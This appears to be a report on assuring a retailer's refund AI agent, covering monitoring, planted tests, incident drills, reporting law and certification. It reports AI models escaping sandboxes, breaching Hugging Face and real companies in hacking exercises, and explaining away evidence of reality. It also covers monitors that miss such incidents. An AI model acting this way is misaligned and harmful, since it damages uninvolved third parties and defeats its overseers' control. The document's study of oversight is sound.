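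Staff can measure the detection rate by planting test cases. For example, they write 100 harmful conversations and run them through the live system on test accounts. A scripted program takes the agent's place and issues a forbidden refund or reveals an invented customer's order. The people who check the alarms don't know which conversations are planted. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

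If the retailer's monitor flags 90 of the 100, its true detection rate on cases like these is at least 84%, with 95% confidence. A clean month then rules out rates above 1 in 10,000, because the upper limit is about 1 in 11,000 even after splitting the 5% allowance for error between the two estimates.

The result applies only to cases like the ones planted. If all 100 are variations on a double payment, the retailer can't use the result to judge how well the monitor detects hidden instructions. The retailer should plant some cases for every path in its threat model, report the results for each path separately, and have people who don't know how the monitor works write the cases.

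The planted cases should also test the people who check the alarms. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. True alarms are about that rare among the retailer's alarms. If its staff also missed 30% of them, the monitor and staff together would catch 63% of harmful conversations instead of 90%, which is barely enough for a clean month to support the claim. Reading transcripts differs from scanning pictures, and Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer. The retailer should therefore measure how often its own staff miss true alarms, and let them reopen an alarm they have just dismissed.

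A monitor can also detect a failure without triggering any response. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reproduced 18 faults in 11 software projects in which a safety check kept running but the evidence never reached the point where it was needed. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language models, a detector correctly flagged text that matched a forbidden pattern, but the surrounding software didn't use that result when deciding whether to block the text, so it went through. In other cases, the software began to accept new forms of content, such as images, while the check still read only text.

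The 18 cases show how to test for the problem but not how common it is, because Liao selected faults that were practical to reproduce exactly. A planted case should go through the whole system, from the chat window to a blocked payment or an alarm on somebody's screen. The retailer should send one through after every software update, and another in each new form of content. When customers start attaching photos of broken vases, for example, the retailer should plant an instruction in a photo.

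### Staged release and thresholds

The retailer doesn't have to give the agent all 50,000 conversations at once. Suppose the agent is much worse than the tests suggested and does harm in 1 in 500 conversations. With a monitor that catches 90%, a staged release might look like this:

| Share of customers | Conversations a month | Harmful conversations at 1 in 500 | What a clean month rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
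| 1% | 500 | 1 | Rates above 1 in 150 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10 | Rates above 1 in 1,500 |
| All | 50,000 | 100 | Rates above 1 in 15,000 |

This agent has about a 40% chance of getting through the first month unnoticed, but almost no chance of getting through the second. The retailer would find the problem after about 11 harmful conversations instead of 100. The early stages contain too few conversations to support the claim itself.

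The retailer should choose the early customers at random, because it would learn little if the agent handled only easy complaints. Even then, the early stages probably understate the risk from fraud. People have little reason to post a trick on a forum while only one customer in a hundred can use it, so attacks may increase as the agent reaches more customers, when the retailer is becoming less watchful.

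The retailer also needs to decide in advance what results would make it suspend the agent. If the threshold is three confirmed harmful conversations in a month, an agent with a tenth of the allowed rate of harm would reach it in about 1% of months, while an agent exactly at the limit would reach it in about 83%. A single disclosure of where a customer lives should be enough to suspend the agent, because the retailer argued that the agent never receives that information.

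UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, builds this idea into the safety case. Its "safety performance indicators" are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, that claim has failed. The retailer could attach a threshold of zero records returned for another customer to its claim about the database. It could also count near misses, which might rise before any money is lost. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out a weakness in the scheme: a crossed threshold counts against a claim at once, but months of good results count in its favour only when experts next review the case.

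### What complaints reveal

Complaints take little effort to collect and don't depend on the monitor, but they reveal some harms much better than others. A customer who receives $200 by mistake seldom reports it, and if the agent reveals a customer's purchases to a stranger, the customer usually never finds out. But a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused has a strong reason to complain. A lack of complaints is therefore mildly reassuring about wrongful refusals, but it is hardly evidence that the agent avoids wrongful payments or disclosures.

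Complaints can also help check the monitor. If clerks confirm 20 wrongful refusals from complaints in a month and the monitor had flagged only 12 of them, it probably catches about 60% of such refusals. Bank disputes provide a similar check for payments. Customers who write in a second language may be less likely to complain, so the retailer should read a sample of the refusals they receive.

### When people approve each action

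The retailer could require a clerk to approve every refund. Dykstra argues that a human reviewer provides real oversight only if they have the authority, time, evidence and interface to step in. A reviewer who sees only a generated summary and an "approve" button becomes a "liability sink", blamed for decisions they couldn't judge. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, similarly says that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It suggests recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what triggers their involvement, where they can escalate a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

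The best evidence that approval becomes routine comes from older technology. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so many of the overrides were correct, but doctors who get used to dismissing irrelevant warnings may also dismiss important ones without reading them.

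A refund clerk would have even less reason to pay attention. Suppose the agent proposes 8,000 refunds a month and four are unauthorised. A clerk who approves them all without looking is right 99.95% of the time, so the retailer can't judge its clerks by their accuracy or approval rate. It can instead plant bad refunds in the queue, count how many the clerks stop, and log how long each approval takes. If clerks stop 45 of 50 planted refunds in January and 20 of 50 in April, the approval step has become less than half as effective, although the procedure on paper is the same.

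The retailer can also ask for fewer approvals. If the payment system sends clerks only the 400 unusual refunds, they have 20 times as long to check each one. Planting 20 bad refunds a month among them would make about one in twenty bad, which gives the clerks a reason to keep looking.

### Changes that should reopen the claim

Huang notes that changing any part of a deployed system, including its policy documents and its users, may change how the agent behaves. The retailer can turn this into a list of events that reopen its claim:

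| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Every test of the agent's judgement, and perhaps the monitor's detection rate | The conversation tests, the attacks and the planted cases |
| A new tool, such as one that looks up gift cards | The argument that the retailer knows every route by which data reaches the agent | The threat model and the list of tools |
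| A wider permission, such as refunds of up to $500 | The judgement of how bad a failure could be, and how hard attackers will try | The impact assessment and the attacks |
| A new group of users, such as customers who write in French | Whether the test conversations resemble real ones | New tests, including the rate of wrongful refusals |
| A new refund policy | The definition of an unauthorised payment | The rules that the monitor and graders use |
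| A broken assumption | Whatever rested on it | Depends on the assumption |

Broken assumptions are the hardest to notice because a safeguard can fail even if the retailer has changed nothing and every test supporting the safeguard was correct when it was run. For example, the courier might start reusing old tracking numbers. The agent's tool would still correctly confirm that a number belongs to one of the customer's orders, but the number would now lead to a stranger's parcel and the stranger's name.

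A change seldom affects the whole case. The database rule works the same way with any model, so a new model doesn't require repeating the 400 attempts to get past it. This is a practical reason to prefer safeguards outside the model.

### Keeping the assurance case current

The retailer can tell what a change affects only if its assurance case records which version and which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on. Such links seem to be rare. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and found that at most 10% connected claims to monitoring in use. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) found the same gap in papers on monitoring, most of which describe a local safeguard but don't connect it to evidence that an auditor could use. Both findings are about research papers, so companies may do better or worse.

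According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of one of Google DeepMind's safety cases, a safety case needs a process for incorporating near misses and odd behaviour, and stated conditions under which it stops being valid. Without a way to keep it valid, even a well-built case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

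Engineers have methods for updating a case without starting over. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes one called ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case affected by an update or a persistent alarm, then uses cost estimates to prioritize the evidence to renew. For the refund agent, a spreadsheet with a row for each piece of evidence would probably be enough.

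Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, goes further and proposes that an agent's authority should shrink automatically when the evidence behind it lapses. The paper is a research agenda for agents that write software, and nobody has yet built what it proposes, but the retailer could adopt a simple version. If the model's developer withdrew the version that the retailer tested, the payment system would reduce the agent's limit from $200 to zero, and clerks would approve every refund until the new tests were complete. A lapsed claim would then cost the retailer money every day, which would give it a reason to renew the claim.

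The retailer can also test how quickly it notices that its evidence is out of date. Dykstra calls this delay "invalidation latency" and suggests measuring it by deliberately changing something, such as a tool's permissions, and timing how long the affected claims take to come up for review. If the retailer took three weeks to notice a real change, the agent would handle about 35,000 conversations under a claim that no longer applied. Dykstra argues for these tests but reports no results from them.

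### Monitoring duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides monitoring between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must have a plan for "post-market monitoring". The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether the system still meets the act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, as the refund agent does with the warehouse agent.

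The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the act defines it, must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the system must be able to record events that help people identify risks and carry out both kinds of monitoring.

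Article 72 doesn't require a provider to measure how many failures its monitoring catches, so a provider could diligently collect data for years with a monitor that misses most failures.

The starting date for Article 72 is less clear than for the act's other high-risk duties. Its chapter is not on the list of postponed provisions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reads it as already in force for AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed provisions include the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the postponed provisions start to apply to the listed areas of use.

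## Incident readiness: showing that failures can be stopped and explained

A monitor limits harm only if somebody then stops the agent, and a plan for stopping it can fail at the first real alarm. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the network filter around its isolated environment and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from the company's own report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until employees shut it down manually, about two and a half hours after the alert.

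OpenAI had a monitor, an alert, someone to respond to the alert, and an automatic stop. It could truthfully have checked off all four the day before the incident, in which only the automatic stop failed.

### What a drill can measure

The retailer can look for failures like this by rehearsing one. At 11 p.m. on a Saturday, an engineer who has told only the head of operations loads altered instructions into a copy of the refund agent that serves test accounts. The line telling the agent to ask for a photo of the damage is missing. Scripted customers then write in at the usual rate, and the agent grants a wrongful $200 refund in 5% of conversations. No real money moves. The results might look like this:

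| Stage | What the drill measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Time from the first wrongful refund until a person acknowledges an alarm | 8 hours |
| Stop | Time from the order to stop until the agent's last action | 2 minutes |
| Revoke access | Time until the last of the agent's passwords and keys stops working | 50 minutes |
| Preserve records | Wrongful refunds that another team can reconstruct from the saved logs | 22 of 28 |
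| Undo | Wrongful refunds that staff cancel before the money leaves | 3 of 28 |
| Notify | Time until staff have a correct list of affected customers and a message to send | 9 hours |
| Investigate | Whether people who don't know the planted cause find it, and how soon | Yes, in 2 days |
| Correct the claim | Time until everyone who relies on the safety claim knows that it no longer holds | Nobody did this |

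The eight hours of detection cost far more than anything else in the table:

> 50,000 conversations a month ÷ 720 hours ≈ 69 an hour
>
> 69 × 5% × $200 ≈ $690 an hour, or about $5,600 in eight hours

That is about 28 wrongful refunds, more than the claim allows in five months. Fewer customers write at night, so a real overnight failure would probably cost less than this, and a midday failure would probably cost more. A switch that worked in 35 seconds instead of two minutes would save the retailer about $16.

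The alarms had gone to an inbox that nobody reads overnight. The retailer can't send every alarm to someone's phone, because the monitor's more sensitive setting raises about 500 false alarms a month, which would wake that person several times a night. But a faulty update produces alarms in bursts. At the stricter setting, which catches 70% of harmful conversations and raises about 50 false alarms a month, this fault would set off about five alarms in two hours. Three false alarms would fall within two hours by chance only about once every two months. The retailer therefore has the system phone someone after the third alarm in two hours.

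The drill also exposed a problem with undoing the refunds. No clerk was awake to review them, so the payment system released all but the last three when its one-hour hold ran out. Extending the hold until a clerk has reviewed each refund would make some honest customers wait until morning, but it would have saved most of the money.

The agent's key to the payment system kept working for 50 minutes after the agent stopped. That did no damage here, but a thief who had copied the key could have used it without the agent. Six refunds were impossible to reconstruct because restarting the software erased conversations it hadn't yet logged. The engineers also nearly overwrote the faulty instructions when they restored the old ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of AI incidents to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and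 reproduce the behaviour. For the retailer, reproducing the behaviour means saving the faulty release before replacing it.

Suppose the same update had made the agent reveal customers' purchases to other customers. Stopping the agent would protect later customers but would not help the 28 whose purchases strangers had already read. The retailer could only tell those 28 what had happened, so it should judge its response to disclosures mainly by how quickly it detects them and warns the people affected.

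One successful drill is limited evidence. If the retailer holds four a year and all four succeed, it can say with 95% confidence only that its plan works at least 47% of the time. It can test single parts much more often, for example by running the stop switch after every update. Full drills are still necessary because parts that work separately may fail together. Some of these drills should start when the usual people are away.

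### OpenAI's 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping jobs its models run in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the service returns. The retailer could copy that last feature, but clerks would have to handle refunds during occasional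 outages.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. In the September incident, about 15 minutes passed before anyone acknowledged the alert. If that person had ordered a stop at once and Control Room had worked, the agent would have run for just under 16 minutes after its first successful question, instead of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. The 35 seconds would have made up less than 4% of those 16 minutes.

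The figure also applies only to research. OpenAI's services for customers run on a separate architecture with its own shutdown procedures, according to 凤凰网, so a retailer that rents a model from OpenAI can't cite the 35 seconds in its assurance case. Blocking a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. A program it has started on someone else's computer may keep running, and a password it has stolen still works.

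### The breach at Hugging Face

The July breach of Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had been wrong to trust isolation, and it was also a failure of detection. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish without human direction.

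The incident began on 9 July, according to reports cited by The Decoder, and Covino and colleagues date the attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose models were behind it. According to KQED, Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

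Those dates don't establish when OpenAI first noticed, or when it first contacted Hugging Face privately. A useful incident report gives both times, because staying silent for a week while checking the facts is a different problem from noticing nothing for a week. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done.

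The speed of the attack also matters for drills. If the 17,000 actions took ten hours, the models acted about once every two seconds, and they would have taken nearly 60 more actions if stopping them took two minutes. The refund agent would handle two or three conversations in that time.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for something similar. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the incident at AISI separately.)

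All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude had to break into an invented target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, and its instructions set no limits on where it could look. But because of a misconfiguration, it did have internet access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the invented target's. It did so in four separate runs, taking passwords and reaching a database of real records.
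- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to go further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
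- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to abandon the task.

In the last of these cases, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, the command for abandoning the task didn't work because of another misconfiguration. Claude tried to give up seven more times. It then broke into an outsider's computer, took control of it and read one person's personal information, stopping only when it used up its allowance of text. Anthropic had given the model a way to stop but evidently hadn't made sure it worked in this exercise.

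The dates in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) show that detection was slow but the rest of the response was fast. The company began its review on 23 July and suspended all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified three incidents by 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic hadn't noticed it before the review. The two victims it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. The registry's own security system removed the malicious package after an hour.

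To disclose quickly, Anthropic used AI agents for the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Muncaster shortened this to no additional cases, which is a stronger claim.

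Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been misinformed about the internet and regularly described what it found there as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents to the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

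Anthropic had tested its first explanation by rerunning the models from points partway through the transcripts. When Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model, whose decision to stop had given Anthropic some optimism in July, continued its attack in most reruns.

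The two explanations require different fixes. If the network connection was the whole problem, Anthropic only needed to disconnect it. But if the models also tend to explain away inconvenient evidence, they might do so in other settings, so the company also has to change their training and its tests. It has worked on both. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything.

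It also admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it replayed the incidents through its newer monitors, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. But a monitor that read Claude's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. The retailer could have the same problem if its monitor read the refund agent's reasons for a payment without checking them against the order.

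### Who has to be told, and when

The main reporting duties fall on the companies that develop AI:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Without undue delay (a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days) |
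| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has the same uncertain starting date as the monitoring duty in Article 72. Once the high-risk rules apply, a business that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer would have no such duty. SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act cover only companies that train models with an enormous amount of computing power, so neither law applies to a business that rents such a model and builds an agent on it.

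Even developers have no duty to report many kinds of incidents. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that exposes a company's data may not qualify. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did about Hugging Face. Muncaster reports that in September, after outside researchers found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a small German wiki, the company said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

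The law most likely to apply to the retailer is data breach law, which doesn't mention AI. Under European data protection law, an organisation must report a breach of personal data to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. One disclosed address could therefore trigger the 72-hour deadline, while 28 wrongful refunds would not. US states have their own breach laws, many of which cover bank details and identity numbers but not a list of purchases.

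These deadlines generally start when the organisation learns of the incident. A retailer that took 44 days to notice a disclosure could still report it on time, so meeting the deadline is not evidence of good detection.

Stan describes a bill in Congress that would let the Homeland Security secretary require a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down, and an order from California's governor telling officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models. The governor's order also calls for regular checks that the switch works, and the September incident supports this part most clearly.

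### How an incident should change the assurance case

Suppose the fault from the drill happens for real the following spring. The new alarm rule works, and the retailer stops the agent after two hours and seven wrongful refunds. An agent exactly at its limit would produce seven or more harmful conversations in about a quarter of months, so the monthly total alone would be weak evidence that the agent had exceeded its limit. But such an agent would almost never produce seven in two hours, so the retailer should look for a single cause.

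It finds that somebody edited the agent's instructions without testing the result. Strictly, the seven refunds don't disprove the safety claim, which covered only release 3.2 and lapsed with the edit. But a retailer that excluded such cases could keep a perfect record as long as all its failures came from untested changes. Customers don't care which release they were talking to, so the retailer should report the refunds alongside its claim.

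The case had depended on an unwritten assumption that only tested releases reach customers. The retailer makes this a separate claim, supported by software that blocks the installation of untested releases and by an attempt to install one. It then looks for anything else that staff can change without a test, and finds the monitor's settings. The 29,956 clean tests of release 3.2 still count, because the fault wasn't in that release. If it had been, the retailer would have to explain why the tests missed it before relying on them again.

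The first explanation may be wrong, as Anthropic's was. "Somebody edited the instructions" is a convenient answer because the repair is easy and nobody has to doubt the model. The retailer can check it by running the same conversations with the old and the edited instructions. If the agent also pays some customers without a photo under the old instructions, the edit made an existing weakness worse, and the clean test results are in doubt. Investigating misalignment incidents is one of the three parts of OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, along with technical safeguards and operating practices.

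### What a clean record is worth

A retailer whose agent has run for a year without a known incident may still need this evidence, because its monitoring could have missed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in five causes a serious incident in a year. Half of all retailers have good monitoring, which detects 90% of such incidents, and the other half have poor monitoring, which detects 10%.

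For a retailer with good monitoring, a clean year reduces the chance that there was an incident from 20% to about 2%. With poor monitoring, the chance falls only to about 18%. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of retailer this is should also raise the probability that its monitoring is poor from 50% to about 54%, because retailers that detect little have more clean years.

Even if the agent really did no harm all year, that doesn't show that the staff can stop it, because they never had to. The person who knew how to revoke its payment key may have left in March, and if nobody has needed to revoke it since, the retailer may not realize that no one else knows how.

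## What certification establishes

Someone judging the refund agent may not have time to inspect the retailer's tests, logs and drills, and may ask for a certificate from an outside body instead. A certificate is usually better evidence than the retailer's self-assessment because an outsider has examined something. For AI agents, the outsider may have examined a sample of paperwork or the agent's behaviour.

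### From standard to certificate

Suppose the retailer wants a certificate for how it manages AI. It chooses ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It then writes a scope statement listing the activities the certificate will cover. The scope could be "the refund agent and the team that runs it". But if the retailer also uses AI to retouch product photos, it could have only that work certified and still truthfully name the same standard on its website.

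The retailer then hires a certification body. Anyone can issue certificates, so national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. The accounting firm Aprio, for example, gained accreditation in July 2026 (O'Bannon, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026). The retailer still chooses and pays the certification body, even when that body is accredited.

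The assessors first read the retailer's documents, then visit to interview staff and look at records. They can't look at everything, so they take samples. Suppose clerks are supposed to approve the 400 unusual refunds that the payment system sends them each month, or 4,800 a year. An assessor picks 25 at random and finds a recorded approval for every one. That leaves a lot of room for missing approvals:

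> 95% upper limit on the share without approval = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

Up to about 540 refunds a year could have gone through without a clerk's approval. The sample is a reasonable check that approval is routine, but it provides little evidence about whether a limit of 1 in 10,000 is met. The assessor also checked only that a clerk had pressed "approve", which a clerk can do without reviewing the refund.

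Assessors sort the problems they find by seriousness. If the retailer had never assessed the refund agent's risks, that would probably be a major nonconformity, and the retailer would have to correct it before getting a certificate. If one approval in the sample were missing, that might be a minor nonconformity, for which a plan to fix the problem is usually enough. A certified organisation can therefore have known faults. The certificate won't list them but the audit report will, so a buyer should ask for the report.

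An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year. The retailer edits its agent's instructions most weeks, so it could release about 150 versions under one certificate, even though its safety claim lapses at the first edit.

### Reading a certificate

Suppose the retailer built the refund agent on a vendor's platform, and the vendor sends this (invented) certificate:

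> ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Scope: AI management system for the development and support of the customer-service platform at the Leeds office. Statement of applicability, version 4. Valid from 3 March 2026 to 2 March 2029.

Five questions help the retailer work out what it has received:

| Question | Answer | Consequence for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assessor examine? | The vendor's way of managing AI at one office | Nobody examined the refund agent, which the retailer configured itself |
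| Against what? | ISO/IEC 42001, minus any controls that the vendor excluded | The retailer should ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the exclusions and the reasons for them |
| When? | Before 3 March 2026, with yearly visits since | The vendor may have replaced the model several times between visits |
| Who assessed it? | The certification body named on the certificate | The retailer should look the body up in an accreditation register, since a logo is easy to copy |
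| What did the assessment leave out? | Other offices, the model's developer, and the retailer's own instructions and permissions | Most of what determines whether a refund goes to the right person is outside the scope |

The vendor's certificate is still some evidence that the vendor would notice and handle a problem with its platform. But the retailer can't present it to its own customers as evidence about the refund agent.

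### What four kinds of assessor look at

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run something. An assessor examines whether the retailer identifies the risks of its AI systems, assigns people to deal with them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so the retailer could decide to tolerate one wrongful refund in 100 conversations, manage the agent diligently to that level and still be certified.

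SOC 2 concerns controls, the measures that protect a company's systems and data. Strictly speaking, it is an attestation, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the controls. The criteria belong to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes them as the framework that licensed accountants use to assess controls over organisations' information systems. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system's processing is accurate and authorised. If the company leaves out processing integrity, an accountant could examine the refund agent's systems thoroughly without checking whether the refunds were correct.

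A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. If the retailer's rule is to cancel an employee's passwords within a day of the employee leaving, the accountant preparing a Type 1 report reads the procedure and confirms that the retailer has put it in place. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also picks some people who left during the period and checks when their passwords stopped working. Type 2 is therefore more useful to a buyer who has a choice, because it includes evidence that the controls worked.

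The list of tests and results in a SOC 2 report, and the list of things the company assumes its customers will do, deserve more attention than they usually get. An accountant can record several failed tests and still give a favourable opinion if the failures seem minor overall. If the platform's vendor assumes that each customer restricts its own agent's permissions, the report gives no assurance to a retailer that copied a clerk's database account for its agent. The vendor can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report, including those of the company that runs the model.

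The AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 reports and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed changes to how a company must describe the system in its report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A buyer comparing two reports in a few years will need to check which version of the criteria each accountant used.

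AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insuring them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors review documents and controls, as they do for the other standards, but certification also requires technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. A certified company must have its agent retested at least every quarter.

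Frequent retesting makes a real difference for something that changes as often as an agent. If a bad edit can happen on any day, it waits an average of six or seven weeks for the next quarterly test, during which the refund agent handles about 75,000 conversations. With a yearly check the average wait is six months, or 300,000 conversations. (Either way, the retailer's monitor should find the problem sooner, and the test has to be one that the bad edit would fail.)

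The AICPA and AIUC partnered in October 2026. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the two assessments. The two complement each other because an accountant can check for months whether staff followed the rules, while testers examine how the agent behaves under attack. However, "comprehensive" is the organisers' own word, and they have an interest in selling the assessments.

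The market is still young. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Two weeks later BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The category is so narrow that being first in it is mostly a marketing claim. A BlackLine customer would learn more by asking which agents the assessors tested and what permissions those agents had.

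The EU's AI Act provides for assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to judge whether products meet EU rules. Providers will assess most high-risk systems themselves, so notified bodies will mainly assess some biometric systems and AI inside products such as medical devices. For the biometric systems, the body assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. For uses on the act's high-risk list, the certificate lasts up to four years, and the body can extend it after reassessment.

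Those testing powers matter because notified bodies have missed a great deal when they relied on documents. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse's breast implants, visited the French company eight times. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the implants or the company's business records. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the medical device rules did not generally require notified bodies to test devices or make surprise visits unless there were signs of a problem, which are few when a company hides fraud well.

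If the retailer itself obtained each kind of assessment, with the refund agent in scope, these are the strongest conclusions it could draw:

| Assessment | Strongest conclusion about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The retailer has a process for managing the agent's risks, and followed it in the cases that assessors sampled |
| SOC 2, Type 1 | On one date, the retailer had suitably designed controls over the systems that the agent uses |
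| SOC 2, Type 2 | Those controls also worked during a stated period, apart from any failures in the report |
| AIUC-1 | The tested version of the agent met the standard, including its technical tests, when assessors examined it |
| Notified body | None in practice, because the agent probably isn't high-risk (for a system that is, that it met the act's requirements, as documented, when the body assessed it) |

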